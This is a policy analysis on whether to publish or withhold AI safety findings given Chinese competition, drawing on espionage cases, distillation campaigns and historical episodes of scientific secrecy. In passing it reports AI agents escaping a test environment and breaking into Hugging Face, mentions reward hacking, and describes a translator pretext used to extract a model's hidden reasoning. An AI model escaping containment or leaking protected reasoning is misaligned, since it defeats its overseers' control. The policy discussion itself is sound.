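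In September 2025 the Chinese government's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued version 2.0 of its guidelines, the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 covers open-source models, catastrophic risks and effects on employment much more fully than its predecessor. Carnegie thought China would need a very good system of evaluations because the country was trying to make frontier AI safer without heavy regulation. TC260 issued version 3.0 a year after version 2.0.

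The Chinese word in these documents, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and officials apply it to political stability as well as accidents. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to what the state wants from AI. A July 2026 study found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements, according to HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). In the September 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models.

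As RAND warned about RLHF, a Chinese company could use a better method, once it is published, to make a model more obedient to censors as well as harder to hijack.

### Whether publication made the models stronger or safer

Published alignment work probably made Chinese models stronger. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all used the published methods, or close variants, on the tasks their customers care about. Nobody has measured the gain, but it was probably larger when the methods were new, because every serious developer now has them.

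*DeepSeek-V4* draws much less visibly on Western alignment papers. Its most prominent borrowings, Muon and on-policy distillation, come from capability research. An opponent of a mandate could reply that American companies now publish less worth borrowing, and that a mandate would change this. If DeepSeek can use a published technique in a major model within about six months, it could probably adopt the honesty method as quickly.

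The evidence that publication made Chinese models safer is weaker. R1's safety training, Kimi K2's practice against attacks and Qwen3Guard all build on published Western ideas, and the models might have been even less safe without them. But R1-0528 and V4 Pro did so badly that publication cannot have helped much against a determined attacker. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models and train away their safeguards or run them without a filter.

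The main obstacle seems to be a lack of motivation. Chinese developers already have access to a large literature on resisting jailbreaks, and many have made limited use of it. More papers on the subject would probably change little unless customers or regulators demanded results. Reward hacking is different because it also makes agents less useful, and Xiaomi worked hard to reduce it. The honesty method would appeal to developers for the same reason, so publishing it would probably make Chinese models both more capable and more honest.

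Even a developer with little interest in safety research may find reports of failures useful, because similar problems could soon affect its own products. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, both reports also came out in Chinese.

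## Whether confidentiality keeps findings from rival states

Withholding the honesty method protects the American lead only if the method stays secret. In the earlier worked example, publishing the whole method was better than keeping it secret once the chance of a leak passed 30%. Nobody knows the real chance of a leak at any company, but known thefts, security research and the copying of American models give some idea of how well secrecy works.

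### Why a method is harder to protect than a model

The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. A training method is usually held in several places, and a thief needs to reach only one of them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the same method may exist as code on developers' computers, as internal documents and as knowledge in its inventors' heads.

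How easily a method leaks depends on how long it takes to explain, how many people need it for their work, where they keep it and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. The honesty method would be hard to keep secret on most of these counts. Its inventors could probably describe the main idea in a few sentences, even if the full implementation took thousands of lines of code. The engineers who train each new model would need to know it. Customers would also notice that the model admitted its mistakes, so rivals would know there was a method to look for.

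A valuable idea can still be easy to steal. Experts told the RAND team that the attention mechanism behind modern language models was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

A stolen method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers. But it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. RAND gives the example of RLHF, which someone could have stolen before it was published and used to make each of their own language models more useful and better aligned.

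### RAND's five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method, from bribery to reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They then describe five levels of security, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Some of the measures it adds |
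|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or company insider | Up to $1 million for a group | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
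| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | Up to $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, travel limits, review of staff publications |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing research so that few people know all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit. At level 5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may have access to another. This restriction is difficult for AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. It would be especially awkward for the honesty method, because proper testing would involve both the people who train models and the people who try to catch them lying.

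Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels practical for almost any company that handles sensitive AI research, and think many developers may already meet them. Level 3 would slow people down noticeably, but defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates, could take years to build, and might require government help.

The practical levels would therefore not stop a determined foreign intelligence service. The most capable countries can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind level 4 is meant to resist. Even for level 5, the report says only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority attacks. A company at level 3 might keep the honesty method from a commercial rival but still lose it to the Chinese state.

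These judgements come from 20 experts, most of them in security, who rated how feasible each attack would be. Only one had a background in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The ratings don't measure how often anyone steals a method. The experts agreed that people were the greatest weakness, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought such measures essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

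### Insiders and people who change jobs

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, including one he was founding. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

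In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage charges required proof that he intended the thefts to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. In August the trial judge found too little evidence of that and threw out those seven convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported a sentence of one day less than a year and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

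The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble effort could take thousands of pages over 11 months, a trained spy could probably do better. But it is unclear how much China gained. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but the Justice Department does not describe a finished one. The documents covered chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and they are much harder to use than a paragraph about a training method.

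People can also take secrets to a new employer without copying a file. Helen Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads when they move between companies and countries. A secret may be only a sentence long, so it is hard to prove that someone took it or to stop them from using it.

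Toner's colleague Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that China attracts AI researchers with recruitment programmes and has coerced others into returning, and that American policies had helped China recruit by driving foreign researchers away. A company that excluded foreign staff to protect the honesty method could therefore drive some of the people who understood it to a competitor. Toner recommends carefully vetting people with access to the most sensitive secrets, but notes that state employment laws may discourage this.

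### Intrusions and leaked code

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. This is the clearest case of stolen algorithmic secrets in Toner's testimony. The intruder did not need access to the servers that held OpenAI's models, because employees had discussed the technology in messages. A company could lose the honesty method in the same way even if it kept its weights safe.

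Suppliers are another weak point. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that provides training data to leading American developers. Toner expects much of it could help train advanced models. If the honesty method depended on specially written examples, a supplier like Mercor might hold them.

In his testimony, Lohn also mentioned a leak that spring of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The code included a defence against distillation, a routine meant to "poison" models built to copy Anthropic's product. Lohn assumed that Chinese developers, whom the routine was supposed to stop, would have noticed it.

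AI could also help China carry out more intrusions. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, to attack real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. In April 2026 Lohn still considered the wider danger more hypothetical than realised.

AI may also make each theft more rewarding. Lohn points out that companies are turning practical knowledge that experienced staff once carried in their heads into digital records that AI agents can use. A hacker can copy those records. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code could accidentally show employees material they aren't supposed to see.

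### Distillation

A rival can learn from a model's answers without stealing anything from inside the company. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company identified nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, from May to July, to Alibaba. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

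Many of these requests sought the model's private reasoning, which Anthropic normally shows users only in summary. In one case, someone told Claude it was an expert translator and asked it to translate its earlier working notes into Japanese. A rival can use such reasoning to train a smaller model to work through problems the same way.

Blocking accounts does not stop every attempt to collect a model's outputs. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers and use middlemen to get around regional restrictions. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers it even harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model.

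Distillation could copy some of the effect of the honesty method. A Chinese developer could give the American model thousands of long tasks, save the answers that admitted mistakes, and train its own model on them. The developer might not learn how the American company had produced that honesty, or how to produce it in a model stronger than the one it copied. Publishing the method would still help the developer, but less than if the developer had no access to the American model.

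Keeping training methods secret while selling the model gives only partial protection, because rivals can distill the model. Findings that never change a product are better protected from distillation. For example, nobody could recover an unpublished study of how models deceive their monitors just by asking a model ordinary questions.

### Other reasons Chinese developers keep up

People disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. In April, Toner thought it was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that China can follow American developers closely. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, and pointed to genuine Chinese innovation, hacking and insiders. In September, the three US security agencies called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

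The agencies had more recent evidence and may have had intelligence that Toner lacked. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither their advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, but not how much distillation improved their models.

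Rivals can also rediscover a method after seeing what it does. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many tests, and published its own recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. However, the US agencies say DeepSeek also used distillation to train R1, so the case does not show independent discovery alone.

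The honesty method would probably follow a similar course. Once customers were using a model that reliably admitted its mistakes, Chinese developers would know the goal was achievable and have examples to study. A subtle improvement to the early stages of training might leave no visible sign, and so could stay secret for much longer.

### How much might leak

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security, the three regimes it compared for *Plan A*.

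The first figure is below 100% because some progress would stay secret even if companies published nearly all their research. The estimates depend on how much progress comes from ideas, such as better model designs, which people can memorise or explain, and how much from improvements to large datasets, which are harder to carry away. Under filtered transparency, researchers would still go home, and the project expects most leaks to happen that way.

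On these figures, filtering what leaves the site would prevent only about 30% of the leaks that would occur under near-total publication. Algorithmic security, which would also confine the researchers, would prevent almost 80%. Most of the protection would therefore come from confining the researchers.

The figures are a poor guide to leaks from an American company today. All three regimes assume an agreement under which Chinese auditors work inside the data centres, and the project expects people who enter and leave the sites to tell their governments about most of the methods they see. An American company today has no Chinese auditors, but it also lacks *Plan A*'s guarded sites. The project calls the estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and does not say how long the leaks would take.

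### Delay and prevention

The missing timescale matters because secrecy can be useful even if it eventually fails. When the United States is only a few months ahead, keeping a method secret for four months could protect much of its value.

Suppose there is a chance *h* each month that the honesty method leaks, and that Chinese developers would otherwise discover it after *n* months. If leaks happen at the end of a month, secrecy delays them on average by

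(1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*) / *h* months.

With invented leak rates, the results are:

| Chance of a leak each month | Chance the method is still secret after six months | Average delay if rivals would need 6 months to find it | Average delay if rivals would need 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 5.7 months | 19.2 months |
| 10% | 53% | 4.7 months | 9.2 months |
| 20% | 26% | 3.7 months | 5.0 months |

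A company with a 20% chance each month of losing a secret would probably lose it within six months, but confidentiality would still delay a rival by an average of 3.7 months out of a possible six. Better security adds only two months to that delay if rivals would soon find the method themselves, but more than a year if they would need two years.

The earlier worked example considered only whether a leak happened, not when, so it may have understated how useful secrecy is at a careless company. Even if secrets always get out, a delay can protect a short lead, so pointing to leaks doesn't fully answer people who want that protection. It is a better answer to anyone who hopes to keep a method from China permanently.

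A leak may also give away less than publication would. A departing researcher might remember the idea but not the settings that made it work, and might tell only one Chinese company, whereas a published paper would give the full method to all Chinese companies. But secrecy would also keep the method from other American companies and outside researchers, who are less likely than a foreign intelligence service to steal it.

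### Whether anyone has stolen safety findings

None of the thefts that Toner, Lohn or the Justice Department describe is known to have targeted safety findings. Ding took information about computing equipment, the Mercor hackers took training data, and the distillation campaigns were meant to copy skills such as programming and reasoning. The OpenAI intruder may have seen safety research in the company's messages, but Toner describes the stolen information only as proprietary details of how OpenAI develops its technology.

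This is limited reassurance, because successful spies may never have been noticed. A thief looking for ways to improve a model would also have no reason to skip the honesty method just because the company had filed it under safety. Training methods probably face much the same risk as other algorithmic secrets. An incident analysis or a study of misbehaviour would be a less attractive target, unless it revealed a weakness the thief could exploit.

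Such weaknesses are becoming more valuable. Lohn warned that AI companies had become more tempting targets because they were holding thousands of newly discovered, unpatched software vulnerabilities. A file of unpublished ways to defeat AI safeguards could tempt attackers for the same reason. A company that withheld the weapons passage while developers fixed their models would need to guard it well, and a government that collected such findings centrally would need to guard them even better.

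Secrecy can give rivals a reason to steal. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to selected organisations, and he said China would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. Publishing test results would give rivals some of that information without giving them the model.

Toner told senators that any decision to require disclosure should consider that sensitive information inside the companies is already vulnerable to espionage. She opposed forcing companies to reveal information that would damage their competitiveness, and she considered training recipes among the more sensitive kinds. But she found little overlap between trade secrets and what the public most needs to know, such as safety test results and a company's reasons for considering its precautions adequate. Under her approach, the company would publish its evidence that the honesty method worked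 and keep the recipe secret, though it might be able to protect the recipe for only a few months.

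## What earlier attempts at scientific secrecy achieved

Scientists and governments have argued before about whether to publish findings that a rival could use. There are well-documented cases in nuclear physics, cryptography, nuclear weapon safety and influenza research, and attempts at secrecy had different results in each.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two or more neutrons, those could split other nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb.

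Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted to keep the number of neutrons out of print. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan Szilard and his friends made in early 1939. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

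Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed, but the plan failed because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The French had heard of it only from a couple of refugees and doubted that everyone would stick to it. They had also read a mistaken press report that an American group had beaten them to an earlier result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). Their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries started official research.

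Physicists tried again in 1940, when Europe was at war. The US government's uranium committee left secrecy to them. Szilard withheld his paper on how a reactor might work, then asked Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many, and graphite, a form of carbon, was the most convenient candidate. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but he gave way when a senior colleague asked him. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also fission. That element was plutonium, which the United States used in the Nagasaki bomb.

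In June, however, the *Physical Review* published a letter in which two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection to fission, described the first step of Turner's process. Protests over the letter helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review committee. Journal editors sent their fission papers to the committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit promised that authors would eventually get credit and that each paper would carry its original date. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

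The secrecy lasted until after the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 letter telling the *Physical Review* that the army wanted to release research where it safely could. Turner's paper came out that year.

### Whether the carbon secret misled Germany

Weart thought that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that also slows neutrons, and never obtained enough. Mark and Scher quote a government history of classification that gives much the same account.

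Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Germany's real problem was its graphite. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and a higher figure means that a nucleus is more likely to capture a passing neutron. A German calculation had put the highest figure at which a carbon reactor could work at 7.8. These are the values after correcting for an error that both countries made:

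| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.15 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 4.1 |
| Graphite that Bothe tested | 7.7 |

Most of the difference came from traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they found in Pennsylvania. German manufacturers had lost their supply of American coke in January 1940, and coke of any kind was scarce because the steel industry needed it. Another German physicist found the boron within months of Bothe's test, but in 1942 the army judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

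The Germans would have learned from Fermi's measurement that pure carbon worked, but not how to get any. That might have led them to look harder. Even so, withholding the measurement, the most famous success of scientific secrecy, probably achieved much less than Weart believed.

The plutonium secret did not last long either. In July 1940, about two months after Turner agreed to delay his paper, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret report that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new explosive element. Germany never built a working reactor, so it could not use the idea.

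### What the silence revealed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the military, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly inferred from this that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to The New York Review of Books.

This probably did less damage than the story suggests. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had also reported on the British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The censorship wasn't secret either. TIME reported it and added that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

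A missing AI paper would attract little notice today because frontier developers already publish little about training, but it would stand out more under a publication mandate. A public log of withheld findings, like the one Navaie proposes, could show a rival which subjects are worth investigating.

### Public cryptography

Encryption scrambles a message using a key. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver had to share the key in advance, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

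The strangers openly choose a prime number *p* and another number *g*. Each then picks a secret number, *a* or *b*, and sends the other the remainder from dividing *g*^*a* or *g*^*b* by *p*. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret and again takes the remainder. Both end up with the remainder of

*g*^(*ab*) divided by *p*,

which becomes their key. If *p* is 23, *g* is 5 and the secrets are 6 and 15, they send each other 8 and 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees only 8 and 19, and working back to the secrets is impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

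Anyone with a computer could use the method. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, regarded it as classified, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). British intelligence had already discovered the method and kept it secret, but others discovered it independently within a few years.

In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work, warning that such papers might break arms export law. The NSA's director later said the employee had acted alone. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if he was convicted. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, and the government did nothing.

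The government used secrecy orders against two patent applications, one for an encryption device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and the other for a cheap voice scrambler designed by three engineers in Seattle. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that Davida could have been fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years for disclosure, and that the order included no reasons or end date. After a public outcry, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

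The case for the scrambler order was weak even by the NSA's own standards. Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an agency account in which two NSA directorates opposed classifying the device. One official thought it was too late because so many similar systems were already public. Inventors had little protection against such mistakes. A U.S. House report found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

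### How voluntary review worked

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. Such a law had no chance in Congress, so he settled for voluntary review. A group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer worked out the details.

Authors could send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

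By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get past review. The review system lasted about a decade, then collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

Wallerstein thought the review worked because the field was small and the reviewers were experts. A few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI safety is much larger, with dozens of papers a month from China alone. A similar review would be manageable only if it covered a few companies or a narrow subject, such as ways to defeat safeguards.

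### What open cryptography gained

Open research gave civilians much better security. RSA, an encryption system that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1977, later protected most encrypted internet traffic. The NSA had reviewed and approved the grant that paid for some of this work, because the proposal was too general for the agency to foresee what the research might produce.

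The NSA also influenced the government's encryption standard, which banks used. It wanted the key cut from 64 bits to 48, and compromised with the designer, IBM, on 56. Removing eight bits left 1/256 as many possible keys to try. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that broke the standard in less than three days. The government then chose a replacement, AES, through an open international competition in which researchers attacked one another's designs. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting classified information.

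The NSA had feared losing access to foreign messages, but Inman later recalled that few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so the agency could read those messages for longer than it had expected. After thieves stole part of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly strong encryption could protect companies.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

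A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters a code, and its guards do not have the code until their leaders release it. This makes the weapon much less useful to a thief or a rogue officer.

The United States shared the basic designs of these warhead controls with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The information could make a Soviet warhead safer without making it more powerful, and the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal. RAND argues that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts was important in making the sharing possible.

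The United States refused similar help to two other countries. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered sharing the locks with Pakistan. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) quotes a newspaper report that the administration decided it could not, although the United States had helped France and Russia with nuclear security. Officials cited legal restrictions. Pakistan suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch that could disable its weapons.

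American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND adds that a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing in both countries, although other circumstances tended to favour it.

The effect of the sharing is hard to judge. Nobody is known to have launched a Soviet weapon without authorization, but the same is true of Chinese and Pakistani weapons.

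### The H5N1 influenza papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government helped fund both projects.

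In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods or the mutations, because it worried that someone could use the details to start a pandemic. Only people who needed the full papers would get them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in wild viruses. The journals were willing to consider this if the government set up a way to share the details.

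The government could not set up a system for restricted circulation in time. Freedom-of-information law might have forced an agency to release any paper it held. A paper with restricted circulation could also have lost the exemption from export controls that applies to published research. Someone would have had to decide which foreign scientists qualified for access, including those in countries that had supplied virus samples and expected to see the results. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

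The advisory board met again in March. It had seen revised papers, which explained, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, on the grounds that the work was not basic research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish.

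*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the board's original advice. The details stayed out of print until then, though Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. Influenza researchers also paused this kind of work for about a year. Nobody is known to have misused either paper, but this does not prove that publication was safe, because even a very unlikely pandemic could be an unacceptable risk.

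### What decided the outcomes

Secrecy achieved the most when readers could not easily use a finding or discover it themselves, and when publishing it would not have helped anyone build a defence.

| | Could a rival use it without scarce materials? | Was there a defence? | How soon would others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | No, it needed pure graphite or heavy water, uranium and huge factories | No | Within months, for plutonium |
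| Cryptography | Yes, with a computer | The methods were themselves a defence for civilians | Within a few years |
| Nuclear locks | Yes, if it already had warheads | The locks were the defence | Unknown |
| H5N1 | Yes, with a good laboratory and skilled staff | Partly, through monitoring, drugs and vaccines | A second team already had |

Like the fission findings, the honesty method needs expensive equipment. But Chinese developers already have chips, so they could use a published training method much sooner than German physicists, who had no pure graphite, could have used Fermi's measurement. Secrecy would therefore protect more while it lasted, but it might not last as long, because AI developers have customers who can study their product and the Manhattan Project had none.

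Research on AI safeguards is closer to cryptography. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. Training methods fit the comparison less well, because encryption protects people even when an enemy uses the same method, but an American company loses some of its lead when a rival's model improves.

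The nuclear locks are the best precedent for sharing methods of monitoring AI agents or checking what a developer has done. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification among the less risky areas for cooperation. The locks are a poor precedent for sharing the honesty method because, unlike them, it would also make the technology more powerful. The fear about Pakistan applies to both kinds of research.

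The weapons passage most resembles the H5N1 papers, because a small group could misuse it and the details matter much more than the general conclusion. But developers could fix the models they run within three months, while nobody could have vaccinated the world in that time. A short delay would achieve more than it did for influenza, provided a legal way to warn other developers already existed. In 2012 officials tried to design a restricted channel after the papers were written, and the difficulty of doing so helped push them towards full publication.

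## What happened when US model testing became classified in 2026

In 2026 the US government began building a classified system for testing how well AI models can hack. This is the closest thing so far to a real trial of a classified channel. The system covers the government's own tests, not companies' alignment research, so the company with the honesty method would not have had to send it to anyone. But the system gives some evidence of what officials do when they can decide what the public learns about AI safety.

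### What CAISI published before June

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American models under agreements with their developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave the testers versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

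NIST did not say how many of the evaluations it had published, but the number seems to be small. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published reports on three DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes another, on DeepSeek V4. That makes at least five reports, but they can't be used to calculate a publication rate, because NIST's count of 40 evaluations seems to cover only tests done under agreements with developers, which would exclude the Chinese models.

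The reports on Chinese models covered more than capability. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A business could use this finding when choosing a model, and it revealed nothing about how American companies train their models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. Officials could therefore stop publication without changing a rule.

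### The executive order and the halt

In April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It had already found thousands of these flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well models can hack (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, would decide which models were above a certain threshold and therefore "covered frontier models". The agencies had to consult NIST's director, but the order does not mention CAISI.

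The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development was covered.
2. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

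An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The final order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. It describes only the benchmarking process as classified and contains no instruction to stop publishing test results.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Journal*'s report, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the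 president's AI agenda, but did not address the instruction to pause reports.

The government soon went beyond the voluntary scheme. It cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, and later that month it pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS.

### The secret framework

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the framework and that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. CBS News found on 10 September that the text was still secret.

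According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covered, who had a copy, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

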